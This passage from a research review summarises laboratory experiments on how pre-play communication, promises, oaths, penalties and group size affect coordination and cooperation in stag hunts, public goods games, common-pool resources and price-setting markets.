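| Clark and colleagues, with a motive to lie | not run | 18.5% |
| Charness, three original versions | 86% | not run |
| Burton, Loomes and Sefton | 52% | 34% |
| Agranov, both players gain | 90% | 51% |
| Agranov, only one player gains | 27% | 28% |

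Excluding the last row, one-way messages always led at least half of pairs to cooperate, while cooperation rates with two-way messages ranged from 18.5% to 91%. Agranov similarly concludes in a survey, *Communication in Games*, that two-way messages are less consistent in stag hunts.

The two best results for two-way messages came from games with Cooper's payoffs, which give a player who plans to play safe no reason to lie. Ellingsen and Östling suggest that the success of two-way messages in 1992 may have depended on these payoffs.

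Agranov's data suggest another weakness of two-way messages, which is that both people have to propose cooperation. With one speaker, 92% of messages proposed cooperation, and both players nearly always followed the message. With two speakers, both proposed cooperation in only 62% of pairs, and players cooperated only when both had proposed it, so a second message could block cooperation that the first had proposed. Each of Agranov's conditions had only about 20 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

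Agranov also ran a version in which cooperation created the same total gain but only one player benefited. Both players cooperated in 2% of pairs without messages and in just over a quarter with either one-way or two-way messages. Speakers were much less willing to propose cooperation in this version. Even the player who stood to gain proposed it only 38% of the time, compared with 48% for the player who did not. Two-way messages did no better than one-way messages, perhaps because doubt about the partner was no longer the problem.

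### When each side's stakes are private

In the games so far, everyone knew the payoffs. In practice, a party asked to give way may be the only one who knows how much it would lose by doing so. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, added this private information to a battle of the sexes game. Each player earned 1 point at their own favourite outcome and nothing if the pair failed to coordinate. At their partner's favourite outcome, they earned either 0.65 points, with a 60% chance, or 0.9, and only they knew which.

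The 144 participants, students at the University of York, played 20 rounds with changing partners. Speakers sent messages about their payoffs rather than their plans, reporting either 0.65 (they would lose a lot by giving way) or 0.9 (they would lose little). They could lie, but 81% of one-way messages and 78% of two-way messages were true.

This honesty is hard to explain when the only speaker is selfish. Someone whose true figure is 0.9 could report 0.65, get their own way and gain 0.1. Standard theory therefore predicts that listeners will learn nothing useful from one-way messages. Honesty can be an equilibrium when there are two speakers, because exaggerating is then risky. If both report 0.65, neither has a better claim, and they may clash and earn nothing.

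Pairs coordinated 69% of the time with one-way messages, 63% with two-way messages and 52% with none. Payoffs followed the same order. The payoff difference between one-way and two-way messages was marginally significant over all 20 rounds (p = 0.078) and significant at the 5% level over the last ten (p = 0.037).

Two-way messages failed mainly when both players reported the same figure. Among pairs who both told the truth, 77% of those with different figures reached the outcome with the higher total payoff, while only 52% of those with the same figure coordinated at all. This problem cannot arise with one-way messages, because only one player reports a figure.

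Cabrales and colleagues credit the speakers' honesty for the advantage of one-way messages, but their payoffs suggest that having one speaker matters more. Players would earn 0.905 on average if every speaker were honest and every pair then coordinated accordingly, and they would still earn 0.875 if every speaker demanded their favourite outcome and every listener gave way. The equilibrium with two honest speakers yields only about 0.67.

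This is consistent with the 1992 stag-hunt result. Players in the York game had no safe option and did not risk being exploited for cooperating. They lost points because they could not agree on who should give way, and a second speaker adds a competing claim. In a stag hunt, a second speaker can give the first the reassurance they lack.

People may also be less honest in other versions of the game. Agranov's survey describes an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which players of a battle of the sexes tended to exaggerate their private stakes, although talking still helped them coordinate. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020), a theoretical paper, concludes that players who disagree can still coordinate, but generally on an outcome that does not reflect how strongly each feels.

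### What silence means

Most of these experiments required the speaker to say something. Outside the laboratory, people can keep quiet, and speaking may take effort or money. If everyone leaves it to others to speak, communication might stop, and cooperation might stop with it.

*Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) tested this with Cooper's stag hunt. Its 250 participants played 40 rounds with randomly chosen partners. Before each round, both players could send a message naming an action or send nothing. The price of a message varied between sessions, and some sessions had no messages.

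| Price of a message | Players who promised to cooperate | Players who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| No messages available | – | 42% |
| 0 | 89% | 87% |
| 10 | 24% | 83% |
| 100 | 11% | 76% |
| 300 | 5% | 28% |

Even a small price stopped most people from sending messages, but they still cooperated almost as often. About 80% cooperated in the first round at prices of 10 and 100, so they did not need experience to cooperate without messages.

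Blume and colleagues explain the result by "forward induction", which means inferring what people intend from the options they passed up. Suppose two players usually stay silent and play safe, earning 800 each. If one pays 10 to promise cooperation, the other can believe the promise, because playing safe after paying would leave the speaker with only 790. Now suppose players usually pay 10 for a promise and then cooperate, earning 990. A player who stays silent could be expecting to earn 1,000 by cooperating, but would have no reason to give up 990 for the 800 from playing safe. Either way, the partner has reason to expect cooperation. Of the game's simple equilibria, only the one in which both players stay silent and cooperate is consistent with this reasoning.

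The reasoning fails at a price of 300. Paying for a promise and then cooperating would earn 700, less than playing safe without sending a message, so players learn nothing from a partner's decision not to pay. The low cooperation at that price suggests that people were responding to whether a message would have been worth sending, and that the option to send one was not enough by itself.

The comparison with the sessions without messages is weaker, because there were only three and players in one settled on cooperation anyway. The finding may also not extend beyond two-player stag hunts. Blume and colleagues cite a market-entry experiment in which people held back messages, hoping others would send them instead, and studies of larger groups in which people used costly messages too little and failed to coordinate.

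Silence can also mean that someone has not decided. In Cooper's battle of the sexes, 27% of players stayed silent when both could send a message, compared with 5% when only they could. Ellingsen and Östling suggest that people who dislike lying may stay silent when they do not yet know what they will do. Silence is therefore better evidence of cooperation when speaking would have been affordable and useful, and when both sides clearly prefer the same outcome.

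### Taking turns

In most two-way experiments both players spoke at once, unlike in ordinary conversation. If they take turns, the second can answer the first, and the two can try to reach an agreement. He, Offerman and van de Ven studied free conversation of this kind in *The power and limits of sequential communication in coordination games* (2019), for games in which the players' interests partly conflict. Their model relies on a "feigned-ignorance principle", under which players ignore whatever has been said unless they reach an agreement that leaves neither worse off than no agreement would.

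The principle implies that talk should work in the battle of the sexes but not in Chicken, a similar game in which the players do fairly well if both give way. Suppose that in the table at the start of this section, each player got 2.5 instead of nothing when both gave way. Without talking, players choosing at random in equilibrium would then earn 2 each on average. A player who agreed to give way while the other insisted would get only 1, and so would do better to ignore the conversation. In the original game, that player would also get 1 by agreeing, but only 0.75 without an agreement. The experiments supported both predictions.

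One-way messages did little in Chicken either. According to Agranov's survey, they raised coordination only from 48% to 53% in Duffy and Feltovich's version. Ellingsen and Östling add that successful coordination can lower average payoffs if both players would have given way without talking.

### Which channel to use

The choice of channel depends on why the parties might fail to coordinate:

- **They want different outcomes, but any agreement is better than none.** Let one party announce its choice, or ask an outsider to suggest a fair one. The evidence for a single speaker is strong in size (95% coordination against 55% with two speakers) but comes from few experiments. The speaker will usually take the larger share, so parties that meet repeatedly may want to take turns at speaking first.
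- **They want the same outcome but doubt each other.** Get at least one party to promise before anyone acts. Several experiments support this. A promise from the other side as well is most likely to help when neither would gain by lying, but the evidence on second promises is mixed.
- **One party would do better without the agreement.** Changing who speaks is unlikely to help much. Agranov's unequal stag hunt and the experiments on Chicken both point this way, though they are few and used different games.

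All of this evidence comes from pairs, and most of it from short, fixed messages between strangers.

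## Why people keep promises that cost them

In theory, selfish players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma ignore promises to cooperate, and most people in Charness's Barcelona experiment did ignore them. But messages nearly doubled cooperation in a Pittsburgh experiment, and communication has raised cooperation in most experiments on prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Some people must therefore be giving up money to keep their word.

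### How much talk helps

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Since the games and stakes differ, the analyst first converts each result to a common scale, often Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average cooperation with talk − average cooperation without talk) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another. Suppose people who cannot talk pay an average of $4 into a common fund, with a standard deviation of $3. A *d* of 1 means people who can talk pay $7 on average. If payments in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average talker pays more than 84% of the people who cannot talk do. With a *d* of 0.46, talkers pay about $5.40 on average, and the average talker pays more than 68% of the people who cannot talk do.

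The chance to communicate increases cooperation in social dilemmas more than any other factor researchers have examined, according to Pavitt (2018) in *The Path to Cooperative Action during Group Social Dilemmas*, which cites two meta-analyses. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled experiments from 1958 to 1992. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 effect sizes and found an overall effect of communication on cooperation of *d* = 1.01. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups. It did not differ significantly between groups that talked before a repeated game and those that talked during it.

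A newer and much larger analysis puts penalties on a par with talk. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and cooperation*, collected six decades of studies. They compared average cooperation across 2,340 samples and also pooled experiments that had varied a single feature of the game. The second method gave these effects, from the *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*:

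| Change to the game | Average *d* | Likely range in a new experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Players can punish | 0.60 | −0.64 to 1.84 |
| Players can communicate | 0.46 | −0.69 to 1.62 |
| Players can reward | 0.46 | −0.88 to 1.79 |
| Larger group | −0.35 | −1.36 to 0.66 |
| Sharper conflict of interest | −0.49 | −1.37 to 0.39 |

The average effect of communication is clearly above zero, but the last column shows how much it varies. In some settings talk may do nothing, or even reduce cooperation. The average is less than half of Balliet's. It equals his figure for written messages, so the newer collection may include more experiments where people typed to one another.

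Larger groups cooperated less in experiments that varied group size directly, but size had no clear effect in the comparison across studies. Both results are consistent with Balliet's finding, which was about how much talking increases cooperation in groups of different sizes.

Jin and colleagues also found that talk helped more when interests conflicted more sharply. To measure conflict, they took what players gain when both cooperate rather than both defect, and divided it by the gap between the game's best and worst payoffs. A lower number means a sharper conflict. In Pittsburgh's prisoner's dilemma it was (70 − 40)/(80 − 10), or 0.43. Perhaps talk helps less in milder dilemmas because more people cooperate without it. This pattern is less certain than the main results, because in the comparison across studies it was no longer statistically significant when they kept only games between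 real people.

### Guilt, or a wish to keep one's word

One explanation for promise-keeping is guilt aversion, a dislike of falling short of what other people expect. Charness and Dufwenberg proposed it in 2006 and tested it with a trust game. Player A first decides whether to trust player B. If A does, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gives A $12 five times in six and nothing otherwise. Before A decides, B can send a message, and many Bs promised to roll.

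Suppose that guilt costs B *g* dollars for every dollar by which A falls short of what B thinks A expected. A roll is worth $10 to A on average. If B thinks A puts the chance of a roll at *q*, then refusing to roll leaves A 10*q* dollars short. B does better by rolling if

10 ≥ 14 − 10*gq*

which simplifies to *gq* ≥ 0.4. A believable promise raises *q*, so a weaker sense of guilt is enough to make B roll. If *q* rises from 0.45 to 0.92, the guilt needed falls from about 89 cents per dollar to 43 cents. On this account, B has no more reason to keep a promise that A did not believe than if B had said nothing.

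The main rival explanation is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects. B then keeps the promise if breaking it would feel worse than losing $4.

Charness and Dufwenberg found that Bs rolled more often when they thought A expected it, and that messages raised both expectations and the rate of rolling. But someone who means to keep a promise may assume the other person can tell. The results therefore fit both explanations, as Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged.

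Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two by switching some people's partners after they had talked. His 192 participants, students in Jena, chatted in pairs by computer before they knew which of them would make the decision. The computer then picked one of each pair to choose between the same two options as B, with payoffs in euros. Half of these deciders kept their chat partner. The rest got a new partner and could read what that person had been promised in an earlier chat. The recipients did not know whether their partner had changed, so those who had heard a promise had the same reason to expect a roll either way.

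Deciders honoured a stranger's promise less readily than their own. If guilt over expectations explained promise-keeping, they would have honoured both equally readily. The table covers deciders who had promised to roll.

| | Same partner | New partner, promised a roll by someone else | New partner, not promised a roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly deciders thought the partner expected a roll (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
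| Deciders who rolled | 73% | 54% | 52% |

Deciders thought that partners in the first two columns had similar expectations, but they rolled much more often for the partner they had made a promise to. The difference was in the same direction in all six sessions. New partners who had heard a promise expected more than those who had not, and deciders knew this, but it had almost no effect on how often they rolled.

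Promises also appear to do more than identify generous people. When partners changed, deciders who had promised someone else a roll were no more likely to roll than deciders who had promised nothing.

Promises explain only part of the cooperation. In sessions without talk, 51% of people rolled, so about half were apparently willing to give up €4 without making a promise. In separate sessions with talk, 74% rolled and the rest kept the money. Fear of exposure was probably not the main motive, because a recipient who got nothing could not tell a broken promise from an unlucky roll.

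Later experiments found that guilt plays a larger role. In 2019, researchers at Sapienza University of Rome combined Vanberg's partner switching with the original trust game, in which only B sends a message. Bs who had made a promise rolled 74% of the time for the same partner and 70% of the time for a new partner who had heard someone else's promise. The difference was not significant. They rolled only 59% of the time for a new partner who had heard no promise. Guilt aversion predicts this pattern. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) also found that people who had made promises were more generous when the other person had reason to expect more.

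A difference between the two games could explain the conflict. In Jena, either person might end up needing the other's generosity, and both could promise, so their conversation could become an agreement. In Rome, only one side made a promise. People may feel bound by a mutual agreement for its own sake, but keep a one-sided promise mainly because somebody is relying on it. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment described here varied only this feature.

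If people keep promises mainly to avoid guilt, a promise is weaker when nobody believes it. If they mainly want to keep their word, it matters more that they made the promise to a particular person, perhaps in return for a promise. Whether a company can have either motive is a separate question.

### What else a conversation does

Only a small part of talk's effect seems to come from showing people what would be best for the group. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, describes two experiments in which researchers simply told players which joint strategy would earn the most. This changed behavior only in the next round of one experiment and had no effect in the other.

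Another possibility is that conversation makes people like one another or feel part of a group. Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, tested this with 216 villagers in northern Namibia who played a public goods game. Some groups could not talk, some discussed an unrelated topic before hearing about the game, and some discussed the game itself. Unrelated talk raised contributions, and talk about the game raised them further. Both kinds of talk helped mainly in groups whose members were not already close.

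People who discussed the game contributed more and understood it better, but their better understanding did not explain the higher contributions. Discussion also did not noticeably change what they expected others to contribute. Hoenow and Pourviseh think people may instead have felt obliged to keep commitments made in the discussion.

Laboratory results are mixed on whether talk unrelated to the task increases cooperation. *How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations*, for example, found that talk about the task increased cooperation in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, but unrelated talk did not. Sending a message about the task and receiving a cooperative one each increased cooperation.

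How specific an agreement is matters too. In Pavitt's own experiments, groups drew from a shared pool of points that slowly refilled. Groups that agreed on something specific, such as "Let's take out five points each round", preserved the pool better and earned more than groups that agreed to take "a small amount". More capable groups might have made more specific agreements, but a specific agreement also makes it easier to see when someone has broken it.

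### Why bare announcements do worst

In public goods games, conversation usually raises contributions more than exchanging numbers on a screen does, which suggests that promises matter for more than the information in them. Hoenow and Pourviseh describe an experiment by Wilson and Sell (1997) in which players who could communicate only by announcing how much they intended to contribute gave less than players who could not communicate at all. Chen and Komorita (1994) and Bochet, Page and Putterman (2006) also found no benefit from announced contributions.

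Prewritten promises can fail in the same way. In 2010, Charness and Dufwenberg let B players in their trust game choose whether to send a prewritten promise to roll. These promises changed neither expectations nor behavior, although promises that people wrote themselves had changed both in the earlier experiment.

Part of the reason is that, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who means to contribute nothing has a strong incentive to promise a lot. If everyone has to announce something, the listener also can't learn who was willing to make a promise. In Rome, where B players could write whatever they liked, those who promised to roll did so 74% of the time for the same partner, compared with 29% for those who made no promise. Letting players write freely therefore gave listeners some help in predicting who would cooperate.

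A bare number also leaves out most of what might make a speaker feel bound by it. Players who announce only a number cannot ask for anything in return or respond to anyone else's offer, so a group will struggle to turn a set of numbers into an agreement. And if players announce high numbers and then see low contributions, they may mainly learn not to trust one another. Wilson and Sell's result is consistent with this, though it does not establish the cause.

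Fixed messages sometimes help. They worked well in several stag hunts and raised cooperation in Pittsburgh's prisoner's dilemma, where the gain from cheating was small. Bare announcements do worst when keeping them is costly and the speaker has no other reason to feel committed.

### Signing an oath

An oath is meant to create that sense of commitment in advance. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) drew on social psychology research suggesting that people stick more closely to commitments they make freely and publicly. Before some sessions, they invited each participant to sign a "solemn oath" to tell the truth. Participants could refuse without losing any money.

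The participants then played a game in which one player, the sender, could announce a choice to the other, the receiver. The receiver could take a safe €9.75 or rely on the sender. Relying on the sender paid the receiver €10 if the sender chose the cooperative action and €3 otherwise, so it was worthwhile only if the receiver was at least 96.4% sure that the sender would cooperate. If the receiver relied on the sender, the sender got €5 for cooperating and €4.75 for not cooperating.

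The oath raised efficient coordination by about half. Senders told the truth and cooperated more often, and receivers trusted them more. About a fifth of pairs still ended up with a worse outcome.

The oath made people more careful and more believable, but senders in this game never gained money by breaking a promise to cooperate. The experiment therefore does not show that an oath would make someone keep a promise in a prisoner's dilemma, where they would earn more by breaking it.

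### Agreements with and without penalties

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied promises that people had a strong reason to break. The players shared a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, where whatever one person takes leaves less for the others. The researchers compared agreements alone, penalties alone, and the two together.

In this series of experiments, eight people each received 10 or 25 tokens per round. They could invest the tokens in the shared resource or in an alternative with a fixed return. The group earned most if it put a total of 36 tokens into the resource, an average of 4.5 each. Selfish players would put in 8 each, and the group would get 39% of the possible gain from the resource.

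Some groups could talk face to face, but each member then decided anonymously, and the experimenters did not enforce any agreement. Players learned the group's total, so they could tell that somebody had cheated, but not who. Groups that met between rounds could still scold whoever had cheated.

When each person had 10 tokens, groups that could not talk achieved 34% of the possible gain, and groups that talked before every round achieved 99%. When each person had 25 tokens, the figures were 21% and 73%, and Ostrom reports that people broke agreements more often than in the 10-token game.

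The extra tokens made agreements harder to keep because they made cheating more profitable. If seven people put in the agreed 4.5 tokens, the eighth earns most by putting in about 20. Someone with 25 tokens can do this and get about 2.5 times as much from the resource as they would by keeping the agreement. Someone with only 10 tokens can at most roughly double what they would get by keeping it. The harm to the group differs even more. If one person cheats in the most profitable way, the group's gain falls to about 98% of the maximum in the 10-token game, but to about 81% in the 25-token game. The drop from 99% to 73% may therefore reflect both more broken promises and greater harm from each one.

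Ostrom and colleagues added penalties to the 25-token game. Players could see how much each anonymous member had invested and could pay a fee to fine any of them.

| 25-token game | Share of possible gain | After subtracting fees and fines | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | – | – |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% | – |
| One discussion | 55% | – | 25% |
| Discussion before every round | 73% | – | 13% |
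| One discussion, with fines imposed by the experimenter | 85% | 67% | not given |
| Discussion, then a vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |

Fines alone reduced overuse of the resource, but people fined one another so much that they ended up worse off than they would have been without fines. Some seemed to fine people they suspected of having fined them. Jin and colleagues' high average for punishment leaves out this loss because it measures cooperation, not what players have left after the fines.

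Fines worked far better when players had first agreed on what counted as cheating. After a single discussion, adding fines raised the group's gain from 55% to 67%, after subtracting the cost of the fines. Groups that voted for their own fines did best and spent little on them. But groups that choose fines may be more cooperative to begin with, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of voting.

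## The number of parties to the agreement

In Ostrom's eight-person groups with 10 tokens each, a single cheat could do little harm. In a weakest-link game of the same size, one person who holds back can wipe out the whole gain. So the number of members does not by itself show how hard an agreement is to sustain. "Group size" can mean three different numbers:

- how many parties sign the agreement
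- how many must comply before the benefit appears
- how many can speak before anyone acts

The number of companies that sign a pledge can differ from the number whose actions determine its benefit. For example, six AI companies might sign a pledge to slow down when the benefit depends on only three of them, or on a seventh that did not sign. Most experiments change two or three such numbers at once, which explains some of the apparent conflicts between their results.

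### How far each party must trust the others

Suppose cooperating pays 9 if all the other parties cooperate and 0 otherwise, while playing safe always pays 7. Cooperating is worth it if the chance that *all* the others cooperate is at least 7/9, or 78%. That figure is the same for any number of parties, but the confidence needed in each one is not. If there are *n* parties, and each cooperates with probability *q* independently of the rest, a party should cooperate only if

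*q*^(*n* − 1) ≥ 7/9

which means that *q* must be at least (7/9)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

| Parties | Confidence needed in each other party | Chance that all the others cooperate if each is 90% reliable | Average payoff from cooperating in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 90% | 8.1 |
| 4 | 92% | 73% | 6.6 |
| 6 | 95% | 59% | 5.3 |
| 16 | 98% | 21% | 1.9 |

A party that is 90% sure of each of the others should therefore cooperate with one partner but not with three.

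Independence is a strong assumption, because parties often break promises for a shared reason, such as a recession. If the others always act alike, trusting fifteen of them is no harder than trusting one, and each needs to be only 78% reliable. Most real cases lie in between. If there is a 10% chance of a shock that makes everyone break the agreement, and the parties otherwise act independently, each party in a group of sixteen has to be about 89% reliable overall, instead of 98%.

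An agreement may also work without full compliance. If six parties sign and five are enough, a party that cooperates needs only four of the other five to do the same. If each of the others is 90% likely to cooperate, independently of the rest, the chance of success is 92%, compared with 59% if all five had to cooperate. If the others always act alike, needing only four of them doesn't improve the chance of success, because either all five cooperate or none do.

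Having more parties than an agreement needs can also tempt each one to leave the work to the others, if those that do nothing still share in the benefit. Ginzburg, Guerra and Lekfuangfu (2023), in *Critical Mass in Collective Action*, varied the size of the group and the fraction of members who had to contribute for the group to succeed. Raising that fraction made individuals more likely to contribute. In small groups the effect was strong enough to make success more likely, even though more people had to contribute, but in larger groups the effect disappeared.

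An agreement can also have too few signatories. Suppose six parties must comply but only five sign, and the five think there is a 60% chance that the sixth will comply. Even if the five trust one another completely, they see only a 60% chance of success, below the 78% they need.

### Sixteen people who cannot talk

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic experiment on weakest-link games. In each round, students at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort from 1 to 7. They received 60 cents plus 20 cents for every unit of the group's lowest effort, and paid 10 cents for every unit of their own. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

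The students could not communicate, and after each round the experimenters announced only the lowest effort. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that efforts varied widely at first but soon fell. By the tenth round, 72% of the students had reached the lowest effort, and it was the most common choice in every group that round.

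The researchers then made effort free for some of the groups. In these groups, 84% of students chose 7 immediately, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. But when effort cost 10 cents a unit again, 84% dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds. The students evidently saw which outcome was best, but a period of high effort did not make them trust one another once high effort was risky again.

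If a student expected each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 rather than 1 made sense only if there was at least a 50% chance that nobody would choose 1. That required being at least 50% sure of a single partner, but more than 95% sure of each of fifteen. Crawford observed that most people seem to think the highest effort is a good bet in small groups but not in large ones. People who expect a large group to fail choose low effort, which makes it fail.

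### Nine people who send messages

Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, used the same payoffs with groups of nine at the University of Pittsburgh. In eight groups, every member sent a message before each of eight rounds, giving a number from 1 to 7 to indicate planned effort, and the screen showed how many people had sent each number. Four other groups played without messages.

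By the end, most members were choosing 7 in six of the eight groups with messages and in none of the four without (p = 0.061). This measure overstates success because one low choice reduces everyone's pay, so earnings are a better guide. Over the eight rounds, people earned an average of $7.60 with messages and $4.44 without, out of a possible $10.40. If everyone had chosen 1 throughout, they would have earned $5.60 each, so failed attempts to cooperate left the groups without messages worse off.

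Messages made no clear difference in the first round, when about 80% of people chose 7 with or without them. At that rate, the chance that eight other people all choose 7 is only 17%, assuming they choose independently. In three of the four groups without messages, one person chose 1 in the first round, and the others soon reduced their efforts.

The messages helped later, when people could announce 7 again after a bad round and see how many others were doing the same. This may have kept them from giving up. Blume and Ortmann suggested that the messages worked as a kind of negotiation. It failed in two groups, where many people announced 7 and then chose less, while others announced and chose the lowest effort. One of these groups fell to the worst outcome even though its members could still send messages.

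In a second game, pay depended on the group's *median* effort, so five of the nine people could secure the best outcome whatever the others did. In seven of the eight groups with messages, most members ended up choosing 7, compared with two of the eight groups without. In this game, messages also helped immediately, raising the share who chose 7 in the first round from 29% to 54%.

So cooperation failed less often when fewer people had to comply, both with and without messages. But the median game also had different penalties for a wrong choice, and Blume and Ortmann ran it at a different college, so the number who had to comply may not be the reason.

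### Suggestions in groups of two to fifteen

Feltovich and Grossman (2015), in *How does the effect of pre-play suggestions vary with group size?*, tested whether talk becomes less effective as groups grow. They varied group size from 2 to 15 people, both with and without talk. Each group played a single threshold public goods game, in which contributions produce a benefit only if there are enough of them.

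In one condition, everyone chose a suggestion of the form "Everyone should choose X", and the group saw one of them, picked at random. In a second, people chose suggestions that nobody saw, which controlled for the effect of thinking about what to suggest. A third had no suggestions. Suggestions increased cooperation and earnings, but the benefit fell sharply as groups grew.

The benefit fell with group size both when only one person made a suggestion and when Feltovich and Grossman showed everyone's suggestions to the whole group. Too few speakers was therefore probably not the main problem, even though a single speaker makes up half of a pair but leaves fourteen people silent in a group of fifteen. Fifteen suggestions are also harder to interpret than one, especially if they disagree. In an earlier working paper on groups of two to seven, *The effect of group size and cheap talk* (2013),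 they found that the content of the messages mattered more than whether there were any.

### Markets with two to eight firms

*Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) reports the experiment that most closely resembles a group of competing companies. In it, 168 students acted as firms selling an identical product to 300 customers, each willing to pay up to 100. In every round, each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100. The firm with the lowest price won all the customers, and firms that tied for lowest shared them. Production cost nothing, so the average selling price measures the firms' combined profit.

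Here cooperating means keeping prices high, which is bad for customers but good for the firms. All the firms must comply, because one firm that undercuts the rest leaves them with nothing in that round. Each firm also has a strong reason to cheat, which grows with the number of firms. If all charge 100, each firm gets 15,000 when there are two firms and 3,750 when there are eight. A firm that drops its price to 99 while the others stay at 100 gets 29,700, which is about twice what it would get by complying with two firms and about eight times with eight.

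The same firms met in every round. They played 29 rounds without talk, followed by 24 rounds in which they could type freely to one another for a minute before setting prices. There were six markets of each size, and these averages leave out the first five rounds:

| Firms | Average price without talk | Average price with talk | Gain from talk (rounded) | Share of rounds with talk in which the selling price was 100 |
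|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 | 60.5% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 | 74.6% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 | 23.7% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 | 12.3% |

Prices were higher in all 24 markets when firms could talk, but larger groups still found it harder to cooperate. Agreements in which every firm charged 100 lasted an average of 16 rounds with four firms but fewer than four rounds with eight firms. In the last five rounds, the average price was about 91 with two firms but had fallen to 39 with eight.

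Even so, the eight-firm markets did better than a standard model predicts. In that model, if one firm cheats, the others respond by driving the price down to cost forever. Keeping an agreement is then worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 50% for two firms and 87.5% for eight. After the twentieth round of each phase, the actual chance was 83%, below the threshold for eight firms.

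Talk also had a lasting effect. Fonseca and Normann ran another six markets of four firms that could talk in the first phase but not in the second. In the second phase, their prices averaged 67, compared with 6 in the four-firm markets that had not yet talked (p = 0.055). Prices did not rise this way in markets that went two phases without talk, so experience alone does not explain the difference.

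### Larger gains from a lower start

Two firms were already getting about half the maximum profit without talking, so talking could add at most the other half. Four firms were getting almost nothing without talking. They gained more from talking than two firms did, but still ended up with lower prices. Eight firms reached only 55 on average, but they also gained more than two firms did.

This reconciles the meta-analyses' findings that talk had a larger effect in larger groups and that larger groups cooperated less. It also means that a large effect of talk is not evidence that an agreement is secure. Even after an eight-firm market rises from 1 to 55, its agreements still fail most of the time.

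The peak at four firms is less certain than the general pattern. The gain with four firms was only marginally larger than with two (p = 0.055), and the gains with six and eight did not differ significantly from the gain with two. Fonseca and Normann cautioned against reading the numbers literally.

In a later experiment, *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018), groups of two, four or six firms chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The gain from talking kept rising with the number of firms, though more and more slowly. Two firms again cooperated more easily than larger groups when they couldn't talk, but the number of firms made no significant difference when they could. One reason may be that a firm that overproduces lowers the price for everyone but doesn't take all of its rivals' customers, so it does less damage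 than a firm that undercuts their prices.

If parties talk mainly when they need to, the agreements seen outside the laboratory will be a biased sample. Fonseca and Normann use this to explain why studies of real cartels find no simple link between the number of firms and collusion. Two firms may keep prices high without meeting, and so never appear in a list of prosecuted cartels.

### When more members help

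In public goods games, a larger group is not necessarily at a disadvantage, even when its members cannot talk. Suppose each dollar paid into a fund returns 30 cents to every member. A contributor loses 70 cents on each dollar whatever the group's size, but the dollar produces a total of $1.20 for a group of four and $12 for a group of forty. Each dollar a member withholds costs every other member 30 cents but does not reduce the return on other contributions, so contributing does some good even if some members cannot be trusted to pay.

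*Group Size, Communication, and Common-Value Public Goods* (Cox, De Geest and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments of this kind with up to 100 people. Larger groups generally did better when each contribution returned little to each member. When it returned a lot, the studies either found no clear difference or found that smaller groups did better.

These comparisons keep each member's return from a contributed dollar fixed as the group grows. If the experimenter instead doubles the fund and divides it equally, each dollar returns 50 cents to every member of a group of four but only 5 cents to every member of a group of forty. Contributing a dollar then costs a member of the larger group 95 cents on net, compared with 50 cents in the smaller group. People in two experiments on group size can therefore have different incentives to contribute.

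More speakers can also help when the group needs information. Cox and colleagues put 189 people in groups of 3, 7 and 21 to decide whether to contribute to a fund of unknown quality. Each token contributed gave every member 1.2 tokens if the fund was good and 0.04 if it was bad. Each person received a private hint about the fund that was right 70% of the time, and in some sessions could tell the others whether the hint indicated a good or bad fund.

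People gained when others contributed, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Yet those with bad hints reported them honestly 79% of the time in groups of 3 and 75% of the time in groups of 21. The extra information in the larger groups mattered more than this slight drop in honesty. When the fund was good but a person's own hint was bad, messages raised that person's chance of contributing from 18% to 51% in groups of 3, and from 23% to 68% in groups of 21. Messages also discouraged contributions to bad funds, and this effect was also larger in groups of 21.

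In a group of 21, one false report does limited damage because the other 20 reports can outweigh it, but one broken promise in a weakest-link game ruins the result for everyone. A larger group may therefore be better at finding out whether an agreement is worth having but worse at keeping it.

The kind of communication may also matter more as the number of parties grows. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* compared nonbinding price announcements with unrestricted written messages in experimental markets. Announcements helped firms settle on a high price only when the market had two firms that were alike. With more than two firms, collusion was about as rare as it is without communication. But in Fonseca and Normann's experimental markets, free conversation still raised prices with eight firms.

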